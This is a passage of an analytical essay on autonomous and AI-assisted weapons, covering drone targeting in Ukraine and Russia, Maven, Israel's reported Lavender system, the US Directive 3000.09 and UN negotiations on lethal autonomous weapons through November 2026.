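Recognising a type of target is much easier than judging whether an attack on it is lawful. CSIS describes a Ukrainian product that can classify infantry, armoured vehicles and artillery, as well as civilian cars and minivans. Both armies have used civilian vehicles, so a minivan near the front may be carrying ammunition or a family, and the software gives it the same label either way.

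The pilot is supposed to make that judgement but may not be able to see enough to make it. In Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив»*, a Radio Svoboda report on the Ukrainian army's use of AI, one user says approvingly that you may not even see the target, while the AI sees it from a kilometre away and puts a square on it. A pilot who attacks on that basis has confirmed the software's classification without checking it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the same problem with a radar track.

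A drone formally takes over target selection when it searches an area and attacks an object of the right type without waiting for anyone to confirm it. The technical change can be small, because the same software that marks a lorry for the pilot can lock on to it. The drone then chooses which lorry to hit, within the area and type of target that people have set.

Ukrainian companies have been developing the parts of such a drone separately. The founder of one company, The Fourth Law, described a five-stage plan to CSIS that starts with terminal guidance and goes on to automatic bombing, automatic targeting, navigation without satellites, and automatic take-off and landing. Each capability is useful by itself, and an army could buy all of them without deciding to buy an autonomous weapon. When CSIS did its research, Ukraine had no formal definition of such a weapon, and its officials often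 used "autonomous" to mean "unmanned". In December 2024, for instance, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people controlled the machines remotely.

In 2025, people still chose the targets of attack drones almost everywhere. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine learning still required general guidance from an operator, such as identifying the target. Ukraine's stated principle is that a person must remain in the loop for combat decisions.

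### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small winged Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the southern Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It crashed into a wall, and the debris killed three civilians, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian summary of a New York Times investigation. One of the dead was Tetiana Bubynets, an 18-year-old accounting student.

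Ukrainian officials who examined the wreckage of the Russian drone found a commercially available minicomputer where the antenna would normally be. They concluded that the drone could steer itself to a type of target it had been programmed to recognise, probably propane tanks, according to an Al Jazeera article republished by Dominican Republic Post as *'Attacks will be fully autonomous'* (2026). Its operators had sent it towards a chosen place (The Insider, *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, 2026). The recognition software was unencrypted, so the investigators could read it (Katola, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, 2026).

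All this evidence comes from one side in the war, but a drone with no antenna and with readable target-recognition code is strong evidence that nobody was steering at the end. It doesn't show what the software detected on that flight, or whether the drone had locked on to anything before it hit the wall.

It is also unclear how much choice the operators left to the software. If they sent the drone to one petrol station and set it to look for propane tanks, they had nearly chosen the target themselves, and the software only selected which tank to hit. If they let it search a whole district, it could have chosen among many sites they had never looked at. Both drones would meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, but in the first case most of the responsibility for endangering customers at the petrol station would lie with the people who chose it before take-off.

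Al Jazeera called the strike the first recorded Russian use of a fully autonomous attack drone. The Insider claimed only that it caused the first documented civilian deaths from such a drone. The Insider's claim is safer because Ukrainian military intelligence had reported in June 2025 that another Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine* (Poda, 2026) reports that Russian developers have since used AI agents in this kind of work.

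Fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, thinks a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of them is plausible within the next few years. She worries that military incentives will push aside human judgements about proportionate force and the protection of civilians. The Red Cross strongly opposes AI weapons with no human involved, while some experts argue that they are safer, according to El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026). A single crash into a wall is weak evidence for either view.

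### How many drones, and how often they hit

In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar estimated that the army wanted to raise that share to at least half in 2025, which would have meant about a million drones (Breaking Defense, 2025). There is no public count of how many arrived.

Official figures cover drones of every kind. In December 2025, Ukraine's defence minister expected FPV drone deliveries to reach 3 million for the year, almost two and a half times the 2024 total, the military news agency ArmyInform reported. The defence ministry signed contracts for about $8 billion of drones in the first half of 2026, double the amount a year earlier (Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year*, 2026).

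AI guidance came into large-scale use on FPV drones in 2025 and on longer-range winged drones in 2026, according to Axe (2026) in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*. From spring 2026, the winged drones repeatedly attacked Russian supply convoys. Interceptor drones have used AI guidance less. Varenikova (2026) reported in the New York Times in June that Ukrainian interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Russian attack drones since November. A Reuters article carried by AsiaOne the same month, *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026), noted that pilots still flew most drones.

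The most widely quoted hit rates come from CSIS, which reports that automatic guidance raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. The figures come from interviews rather than a controlled comparison, and some of the people interviewed sell the technology. The gain also depends on whom the drone replaces:

| Drone | Reported success rate |
|---|---|
| Most small FPV missions, according to front-line operators | 10–15% |
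| FPV missions flown by highly skilled operators | 30–50% |
| Drones with AI guidance | 70–80% |

Compared with a highly skilled pilot, the guided drone would be 1.4 to 2.7 times as likely to succeed, rather than the three to four times that CSIS gives for drones in general. "Success" is also a loose standard, because soldiers expect the drone to hit within a "reasonable radius" of the target. That may be good enough for an attack on a tank in a field, but on a street, a strike within that radius could hit someone's home.

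Soldiers' accounts of AI targeting are mixed. *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, published by The Gaze, cites a Reuters report in which a pilot in the Kharkiv region said he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away without AI guidance. But a pilot from the 110th Brigade told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "still raw, unfinished tech" that handled moving vehicles badly. Manufacturers say that one common system can hit vehicles moving at 80 km/h. They may be describing a vehicle on a good road on a clear day, and the pilot one on rough ground.

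Ukraine has a large collection of video evidence that could help assess drone strikes. Units submit videos of their strikes to earn points for equipment, and about 95% of drone units have joined the scheme, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Over 181,000 drones, EW systems and other equipment delivered to front* (2026). However, confirmed strikes alone are not enough to calculate a hit rate, which also requires a count of the flights that missed. Even a hit rate would not show whether drones hit the right targets, because an accurate strike on a civilian minivan would count as a hit.

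### Loitering munitions and the Kargu

A loitering munition flies over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then dives into the target. Some could search for targets long before the war in Ukraine, including Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990 and attacks radars when it detects their signals. No person approves each target, so Harpy is an autonomous weapon by the usual definition. Its task is narrow because few things other than air-defence radars emit the signals it detects. Recognising targets by camera is far harder, because the weapon has to distinguish soldiers from farmers and army lorries from delivery lorries.

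The best-known claim about a camera-guided loitering munition concerns the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM. In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces allied to the Libyan government had hunted down retreating troops the year before with drones and with "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2. The panel added that the weapons' programming let them attack without a data connection to the operator. Newspapers around the world presented this as the first killing by an autonomous robot.

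The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or establish that the ones used in Libya were choosing their own targets at the time. STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, later said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM had advertised the Kargu's machine learning and image processing, so both the advertising and the denial suited the company when it made them. There is good evidence that somebody used the Kargu-2 in Libya, but it is unproven that one chose and killed a person there. A wreck alone might not settle the matter, because a drone that can attack either autonomously or under an operator's control looks the same afterward in both cases.

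### Maven

Software can also do much of the work of choosing targets without being inside a weapon. A targeting system collects satellite images, drone video, intercepted calls and other data, picks out possible targets and presents them to an officer. The officer decides whether to attack, and an aircraft or gun crew carries it out. In the sequence Anderson and colleagues described, this is only the alert arrangement, which leaves the most to people.

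The American version began in 2017 as Project Maven, which trained software to recognise objects in drone video. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, combines data from many sources on one map and was built largely by Palantir. In February 2024, Schuyler Moore, a senior official at US Central Command, told Bloomberg that Maven had helped find targets for American air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. She said people checked its suggestions at every step. In exercises, software that recommended the order of attack or the best weapon had often done worse than people.

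Bloomberg also published rare figures on Maven's speed and accuracy. Soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. One officer could approve about 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, which cuts the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. If the software makes more mistakes than a person would, the officer needs more time per target to catch them.

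The software also reduces the number of people needed for targeting. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that about 20 people in the corps with Maven could match the output of a targeting cell that had needed about 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025.

### The Israeli systems

The most serious allegations concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published accounts by six Israeli intelligence officers in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner, *Local Call*. They described software called Lavender, which scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be members of an armed group. The officers said that, at its peak, it had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. A related system, the Gospel, proposed buildings to attack. Another, called Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when a marked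 man entered his home. As a result, many of the attacks killed families.

According to these officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time, and then let them treat its output almost as an order. One said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that it was a man. If every name on the list had received a review of that length, the whole job would have taken:

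- 37,000 × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours

One person could do this in 26 eight-hour days. An error rate of 10% across the list would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked. Nobody outside the Israeli military knows how many people on the list it attacked, so that figure is not an estimate of wrongful deaths.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently to verify that it met the requirements of international law.

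In both accounts, software organised the intelligence and people approved the strikes. The accounts differ on whether the software scored individuals and how much the analysts checked. Some evidence on scoring comes from the military itself. In a 2023 talk, which the Guardian reported the following year, an Israeli colonel described how his unit had used machine learning in 2021 to find unknown members of an armed group from those it already knew. The claim that reviews took 20 seconds rests on anonymous testimony. Several officers gave similar accounts at some risk to themselves, which makes them credible, but six people can't show how the whole army worked. Israel could answer much of the criticism by releasing the times and outcomes of its reviews.

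Commanders had also set limits in advance. The officers told Abraham that, early in the war, the military allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. In December 2024 the New York Times reported on an order from the first day of the war that let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The military acknowledged that it had changed its rules but maintained that its attacks were lawful. Both investigations reported that the military estimated how many people were in a building partly by a formula based on mobile-phone use in the area, which could be badly wrong for a particular house.

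This resembles permission by exception. A person still ordered the strike, but a rough automatic estimate and a fixed limit reportedly determined whether anyone more senior had to consider it. An army can therefore adopt the same principle before it has a weapon that could apply it without a person.

### Targeting networks in Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine and Russia are both building networks that connect drones, maps and weapons. Ukraine's is called Delta, and Russia has been issuing one called Svod to front-line units after trials in late 2025. Marina Miron, a researcher at King's College London, explained in an Al Jazeera article that when a drone spots something, the software can place it on a live map and alert the nearest artillery unit. Finding and destroying a target then takes minutes.

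Ukraine also uses software from Palantir, which advertises its Gotham platform as an "AI-powered kill chain", according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026). Commanders used to wait hours or days for information held in systems that could not share data quickly.

Both armies claim that the software offers options and a commander chooses. Miron said it was impossible to find out how far that was true, and added, "Under time and pressure, commanders often do as AI suggests." No one has published review times or error rates for Delta or Svod.

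Danylo Tsvok, who runs the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, wants a single system that recommends decisions at every level, from front-line units to strategic command. He told Reuters that AI could eventually work faster than the people in the loop, who would then slow decisions down. "How do we keep up with making decisions that autonomous systems propose?" he asked (AsiaOne). In asking this, he treats the person's thinking time as a delay to be reduced, although the human-in-the-loop principle is supposed to protect that time.

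### Approving a choice that software has made

Suppose that 100,000 adults live in an area and software marks 1,000 of them as militants. An officer reviews the 1,000, rejects 50 and approves the rest. The officer formally made every decision to attack, but the software did most of the selection, because it excluded 99,000 people and the officer excluded 50.

The software can also influence the 1,000 remaining decisions, because it determines which evidence appears on the screen and which name comes first. A score of 92% looks precise even if the data behind it are poor. A reviewer can usually approve a target with one action, but may have to explain a refusal to a commander who wants more targets. *+972*'s sources described this pressure and said the army lowered the score needed for an attack on days with too few targets.

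The number of refusals alone doesn't show whether the officer has any real influence. If 10% of the 1,000 names are wrong, an officer who rejects 50 at random removes only about five of the 100 mistakes, while one who examines the evidence and finds 50 mistakes removes half. To demonstrate human control, an army would have to test how many known mistakes its reviewers catch, for example by secretly adding false targets to the list in training.

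The tracking condition for meaningful human control leads to the same test, because it requires the officer's answer to depend on the relevant facts. An officer who checks only that the target is a man will approve a strike on a male teacher as readily as one on a fighter. The review would catch a woman the software marked by mistake, but almost no other mistakes.

People still had a great deal of control over the process the Israeli officers described. They decided what score was high enough, how many civilian deaths to accept, and whether to strike men in their homes. If the accounts are accurate, those general decisions did more to determine who died than the approval of any particular strike. The responsibility therefore lies largely with the commanders who set the rules, even though other officers approved the individual strikes.

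Armies can review targets carefully if they assign enough people to the work. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of Israel's armed forces, said in 2023 that the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that an AI system had produced 100 a day during the fighting of 2021. If a proper check of one target takes an hour, 100 targets need 13 analysts working eight-hour days. That is a small number for an army, but it would offset some of the time and staff that armies buy the software to save.

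## Where governments have tried to draw the line for weapons

No treaty on autonomous weapons exists, so Russia did not break one when it sent a self-guiding drone to Zaporizhzhia. The general laws of war apply to every weapon, but governments disagree about whether those laws are enough when a machine picks the target. The United States has had its own policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. Since 2014, states have discussed an international agreement under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers.

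### The American directive

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It is an internal policy, so the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon in the usual way, as one that can select and engage targets by itself. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) quotes its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which is intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may still find and track possible targets, rank them, time the shot and steer itself, as long as a person selects the targets.

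Both kinds of weapon must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", but in a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States explained that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. It added that human judgement covers broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control of it. A commander who studied an area and then sent a drone to destroy any tank in it could therefore comply without seeing a tank.

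The directive allows autonomous weapons and does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe otherwise. Most of these weapons need extra approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before forces receive them. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the head of research for the first and the head of acquisition for the second. Among other things, they check that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended or, if it cannot, will stop or ask an operator for further input. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

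The 2023 version exempts four groups of weapons from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against sudden or massed attacks, if they target objects rather than people
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, with the same limit on targets
- autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as electronic jamming

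The exemption for crewed ships and bases covers the automatic modes of Phalanx and Patriot.

Another provision addresses the jamming that has driven automation in Ukraine. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle loses contact with its operator, it must not attack targets that no authorised person has selected. A drone may finish an attack on the lorry its pilot locked on to, but it may not look for a different one. An American drone designed to do that would count as an autonomous weapon and have to go through the senior review.

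The policy may soon change. In June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering officials to update the directive within 90 days, according to the Xinhua correspondent 谭 (2026), who drew on a Washington Post investigation in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. The government had not published a new version by late September. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

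### What it means to select a target

The American definitions settle some cases easily and leave others open.

| Weapon and order | Who picks the particular object | Category under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that flies to fixed coordinates | Person | Semi-autonomous |
| Drone with terminal guidance, locked on to a lorry by its pilot | Person | Semi-autonomous |
| Missile fired at one ship, which its seeker must find after launch | Person, if the seeker is likely to find only that ship | Depends on how the crew uses it |
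| Drone sent to destroy the lorries in one convoy | Person picks the convoy, drone picks each lorry | Semi-autonomous if the convoy is a "specific target group" |
| Drone sent to destroy any tank in a district | Drone | Autonomous |

The missile that finds its target after launch shows how the category can change while the weapon stays the same. Suppose that a crew last saw an enemy frigate ten minutes before the missile's seeker switches on. At 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), the frigate could be anywhere in a large circle:

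- Radius: 15.4 × 600 ≈ 9,200 metres
- Area: π × 9.2² ≈ 270 square kilometres

If the frigate is the only ship in that circle, the crew has chosen the target and the missile only has to find it, but if three other ships are also there, the seeker's software may select which ship to hit. The directive treats such a missile as semi-autonomous when the crew follows procedures that make it likely only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view. Sari notes that widening the search until the seeker may attack any member of a class makes the missile much more like an area-searching weapon.

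The phrase "specific target groups" causes a similar difficulty. Ten lorries an officer is watching on a screen are clearly a group. "Every enemy lorry in the valley today" is closer to a category, because it includes lorries that arrive after launch and that the officer has never seen. One workable test would be whether the officer could list the targets before launch. The directive does not include that test, so a force could describe a broad category as a group and avoid the review.

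UN negotiators have faced the same problem. A draft from December 2025 stated that setting the parameters of a target was not enough to exclude a weapon. A June 2026 draft excluded a weapon when the people planning or carrying out the attack determined "the specific target or group of targets". For example, an officer who tells a drone what a tank looks like has only set parameters, but would determine the target by pointing to a particular tank.

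Small changes in the definition's wording also affect which weapons it covers. In November 2024 the negotiators provisionally agreed on a definition covering a system that can "identify and/or select" a target and engage it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Later drafts required the system to identify, select *and* engage. The narrower wording could exclude existing weapons, depending on how a government interprets "select". In 2018 Britain suggested that Phalanx could detect a target from parameters a person had set, but could not both detect and select one by its own reasoning. Under the American directive, Phalanx in automatic mode does select targets, and an exemption permits its use. Britain and the United States could therefore accept the same treaty text but disagree about whether it covers Phalanx.

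Sari argues that selecting a target involves several steps. In NATO's planned attacks, political leaders first decide which kinds of target forces may attack. Analysts then find and describe candidates, officers and lawyers check them, and commanders rank them and approve some. Just before firing, someone must confirm that the object in view is the approved target. A Harpy searching for radars performs only the last part of this process, since people have already chosen the type of target and the area. Sari therefore wants negotiators to specify which tasks people and machines each perform, instead of arguing over the words that join "identify" and "select".

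### The Red Cross proposal

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has proposed banning autonomous weapons that are designed or used to attack people, and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would allow other autonomous weapons but limit their targets, the area and duration of their use, and the number of attacks they can make. A person would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off in time.

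The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on anti-personnel weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The organisation finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces or armed groups would acquire them. The ban would not protect everyone from autonomous attacks, because a weapon that recognises tanks could still kill the crew inside one.

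The ICRC would allow autonomous attacks only on military objectives *by nature*, such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars. The law also lets armed forces attack some civilian objects because of their use, purpose or location, but unlike a tank, these can stop being lawful targets before the weapon strikes. The ICRC's example is a bus that has carried soldiers but has since returned to civilian service and may be full of commuters.

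In the cases from Ukraine, this limit would allow an autonomous drone to look for armoured vehicles, but not for propane tanks at a petrol station or civilian minivans, even though both armies use minivans to carry supplies. Even if an army had good evidence that a particular minivan was carrying ammunition, a person would have to choose it as the target. This would be a real military disadvantage, because an army that lost its radio links could no longer attack such vehicles with drones that search by themselves.

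The limits on area and duration work by reducing the number of chances to make a mistake. Suppose that one civilian vehicle an hour enters each square kilometre of a search area, and that the software wrongly attacks 1% of them:

| Search | Civilian vehicles encountered | Expected mistaken attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 square kilometres for 6 hours | 60 | 0.6 |
| 2 square kilometres for 1 hour | 2 | 0.02 |

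The smaller search reduces the expected mistakes by a factor of 30 without any improvement in the software. A limit of one attack per weapon would also cap the damage from a fault that made it misidentify every vehicle it saw. As with driverless parking in Stuttgart, people can make up for some of the machine's weaknesses by restricting where it works, though clearing civilians from a battlefield is harder than clearing a lane in a garage.

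### Two tiers, or the law as it stands

Many governments favour what diplomats call a two-tier approach, which would ban autonomous weapons that can never comply with the laws of war and regulate those that can. Its support is wide partly because governments can agree on it while disagreeing about what belongs in each tier. If the ban covers only weapons that are already unlawful, it adds clarity but prohibits nothing new. The ICRC's proposal has the same structure, but its ban on autonomous anti-personnel weapons would go beyond existing law.

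The United States and Russia oppose new binding rules. At the 2026 conference on the weapons convention, the United States favoured voluntary norms and Russia maintained that existing law governs autonomous technology, according to the legal news site Jurist. Their position has some merit, because the laws of war already ban attacks on civilians and indiscriminate weapons, whatever the technology, and a new definition could accidentally prohibit a weapon that harms fewer civilians than its alternatives. In 2023 the United States and six allies submitted draft articles with prohibitions based on existing law.

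The weakness of this position is that existing law leaves open an important question about timing. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that also requires attackers to cancel unlawful attacks, obliges those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. An officer who fires a missile at a building can do this before launch, but an officer who sends a drone to look for tanks does not yet have a particular tank to verify.

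The ICRC suggests that people must finish verifying the target before launching the weapon. Sari disagrees, arguing that the duty applies to the actual object under attack, so it cannot be complete until the weapon has found that object. The same problem affects the legal duty to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, because nobody can weigh these properly without knowing where the target is and who is nearby. On Sari's reading, either the machine performs part of a legal duty or a person must rejoin the decision after launch. Governments that consider existing law sufficient still have to decide which of these it requires.

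The rules for conditional automation in cars are much more precise than those for autonomous weapons. UN Regulation 157 gives a driver at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car begins an ordinary automatic stop. No rule on autonomous weapons sets a limit, in minutes or hours, on the time between a commander's last judgement and the attack.

### Command instead of control

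Some military thinkers would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". "Control" suggests that a person can influence the weapon while it operates, whereas "command" emphasizes the decision to use it, including the orders, limits and chain of responsibility that a commander sets beforehand.

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the Australian researcher Kate Devitt proposed a version of this idea called an "advance control directive". A commander would specify in advance what an autonomous weapon may do when people will be too slow or too inattentive to decide at the time, and would remain responsible for the result. Devitt compared this with an advance care directive, in which a patient decides which treatments doctors may give if the patient later becomes unable to choose.

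The idea fits Phalanx well, because the captain makes the meaningful decisions before any missile appears. It also avoids the pretence that watching a screen amounts to control. Roorda's defence of targeting procedures, described earlier, rests on a similar view.

But a commander's order, unlike a patient's directive, puts other people at risk. Its usefulness also depends on how accurate the commander's forecast is. A ban on attacking vehicles near a school helps only if the weapon can recognise the school or the commander has marked it on a map. If Sari is right about verification, a commander cannot complete the legal checks before the weapon has found its target, even with a carefully written order. Command may therefore be enough for a gun that defends a ship from missiles but not for a drone that searches a town. A treaty that used the word "command" without limiting targets, area and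 time could allow both weapons.

### The UN draft and what negotiators removed

Progress at the UN has been slow. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) reports that the convention's parties agreed in 2019 that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons. Traffic law can release the person in the driver's seat from some duties because a company takes them on, but countries in the weapons talks have never agreed to a comparable release for commanders. UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* records that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called in 2023 for a binding ban by 2026 on weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the law.

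In 2023 the parties gave a group of government experts a narrower task, to formulate by consensus the elements of an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the work. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft from that December, required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures to achieve it:

- Keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations and due regard for ethics.
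- Limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission, including by learning during use.
- Make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself.
- Confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

These measures came close to the ICRC's limits, but by July 2026 the draft no longer included the restriction on targets. The ICRC still considered the text a strong basis for negotiations and asked governments to keep the rest, including a requirement that weapons identify, select and attack targets predictably and reliably.

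That requirement was dropped in the last hours of the experts' final session. The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats had pushed to remove it, along with references to ethical considerations and a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026) highlighted the loss of human review. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) placed the changes in the final 15 hours. According to 谭, the two countries each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice the number of diplomats in most other delegations, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. The Post relied partly on anonymous sources, but its reporters had also seen documents from the talks.

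The experts adopted the shortened text on 4 September 2026. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "combination of one or more weapons and ..." that can identify, select and attack a target with fatal results without an operator intervening (quoted in Sari's commentary *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which suggested that each one was necessary for the weapon to work. A military weather station might help a missile battery, for example, but the battery can fire without it. The group's chair said the new wording meant essentially the same thing. Sari doubts this because networked sensors, software and weapons can operate together in combinations that change from one attack to the next. He warns that equipment that is not itself a weapon might then need legal review as part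 of one.

The wider wording has the advantage that it can cover targeting networks like those in Ukraine. If a drone spots a rocket launcher, software on a distant server classifies it, and a gun fires automatically, the combination meets the definition even though no single machine has done everything. If an officer has to approve each shot, it probably does not. But the definition does not require the officer to examine anything, so even an approval after 20 seconds would keep the network outside it. The requirement for human review might have addressed that problem, but it was among the safeguards that negotiators removed.

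Supporters of a treaty still thought the text was worth using. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that it did not reflect all the progress made but gave negotiators enough to start. Automated Decision Research reported in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) that support for negotiations based on the group's work had grown from 42 states to over 70 in a year.

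### The Seventh Review Conference

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the text. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate one by 2028, but that the proposal changed in the last days of the conference.

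| Time | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate", still in dispute | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
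| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" by consensus | An instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate", and its delegation said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The final mandate gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

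The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the result a "significant step forward". This has some merit, because the experts previously had to produce elements of an instrument and must now draft the instrument itself. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots criticised a weak mandate that would delay a ban on anti-personnel weapons. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, called the result an "empty agreement". The critics' main point is hard to answer, because Russia and the United States can each use the consensus rule again in 2028.

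The number of governments that favor a binding treaty is large but easy to overstate. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts all 98 as supporters in its headline, but Jurist describes them as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. A government open to negotiations may still reject the resulting rules, especially a ban on weapons that target people.

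Løvold concluded that states serious about new rules would have to pursue them elsewhere. Groups of willing states did this after earlier talks under the same convention fell short, negotiating separate treaties that banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia joined them. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way could contain much clearer limits than anything Russia would accept in Geneva, but it would not bind the countries that blocked negotiations there. Its members might also leave. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the mine treaty because they feared an attack by Russia.

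## Whether the gradual path of cars can extend to lethal decisions

Negotiators in Geneva have argued for more than a decade about the point at which a weapon becomes autonomous. Anderson and colleagues predicted this difficulty in 2014. They argued that automation is a continuum, that weapons would move along it in small steps as cars do, and that a ban on fully autonomous weapons would therefore fail. Their opponents agree that the steps are small, but want governments to set a limit before armed forces take the last one.

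### The case for letting weapons follow cars

Anderson and colleagues expected much of the technology to come from civilian industry, which develops sensors and decision-making software for its own purposes. People already trust automatic landing systems with their lives and rarely discuss it. They wrote that a generation that grows up trusting self-driving cars will probably demand "as a moral matter" that armies use similar technology to reduce the harm of war. On this view, systems should be judged by how well they work.

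Two of the three, Anderson and Waxman, had made the same comparison a year earlier in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They called steady automation inevitable but said it could still be subject to ethical control. They wanted rules to develop alongside the weapons, and pointed out that the first autonomous weapons would mostly fight other machines or operate where there are few civilians, as in an attack on a submarine. They thought critics were wrong to start from the hardest case, a robot in a crowded town. In a later chapter, *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, Anderson and Waxman (2017) found it inconceivable that armies would not adopt the automation that private cars were adopting, for targeting as well as navigation.

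The case against a ban depends on the similarity between supervised and autonomous weapons. A weapon whose operator can veto its attacks needs almost the same hardware and software as one with no operator, so engineers could probably make it autonomous by reprogramming it. The veto's value depends on the operator's training and workload, which an outsider could not see by inspecting the weapon. Governments that violated the ban would gain an advantage over those that complied. Civilians might also lose the protection of weapons that aim better than frightened or angry soldiers.

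The forecast about public trust may well be correct, but trust in cars is not evidence about weapons. People learn to rely on automatic braking because it works on ordinary roads, and its success there doesn't show how well targeting software can distinguish a fighter from a farmer.

### The case for a limit

Peter Asaro wants a treaty that would require a considered human decision in every use of lethal force. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, separates two questions that Anderson and colleagues tend to merge: whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions with an acceptable number of mistakes, and whether it ought to make them at all. Tests might answer the first question, but they cannot answer the second.

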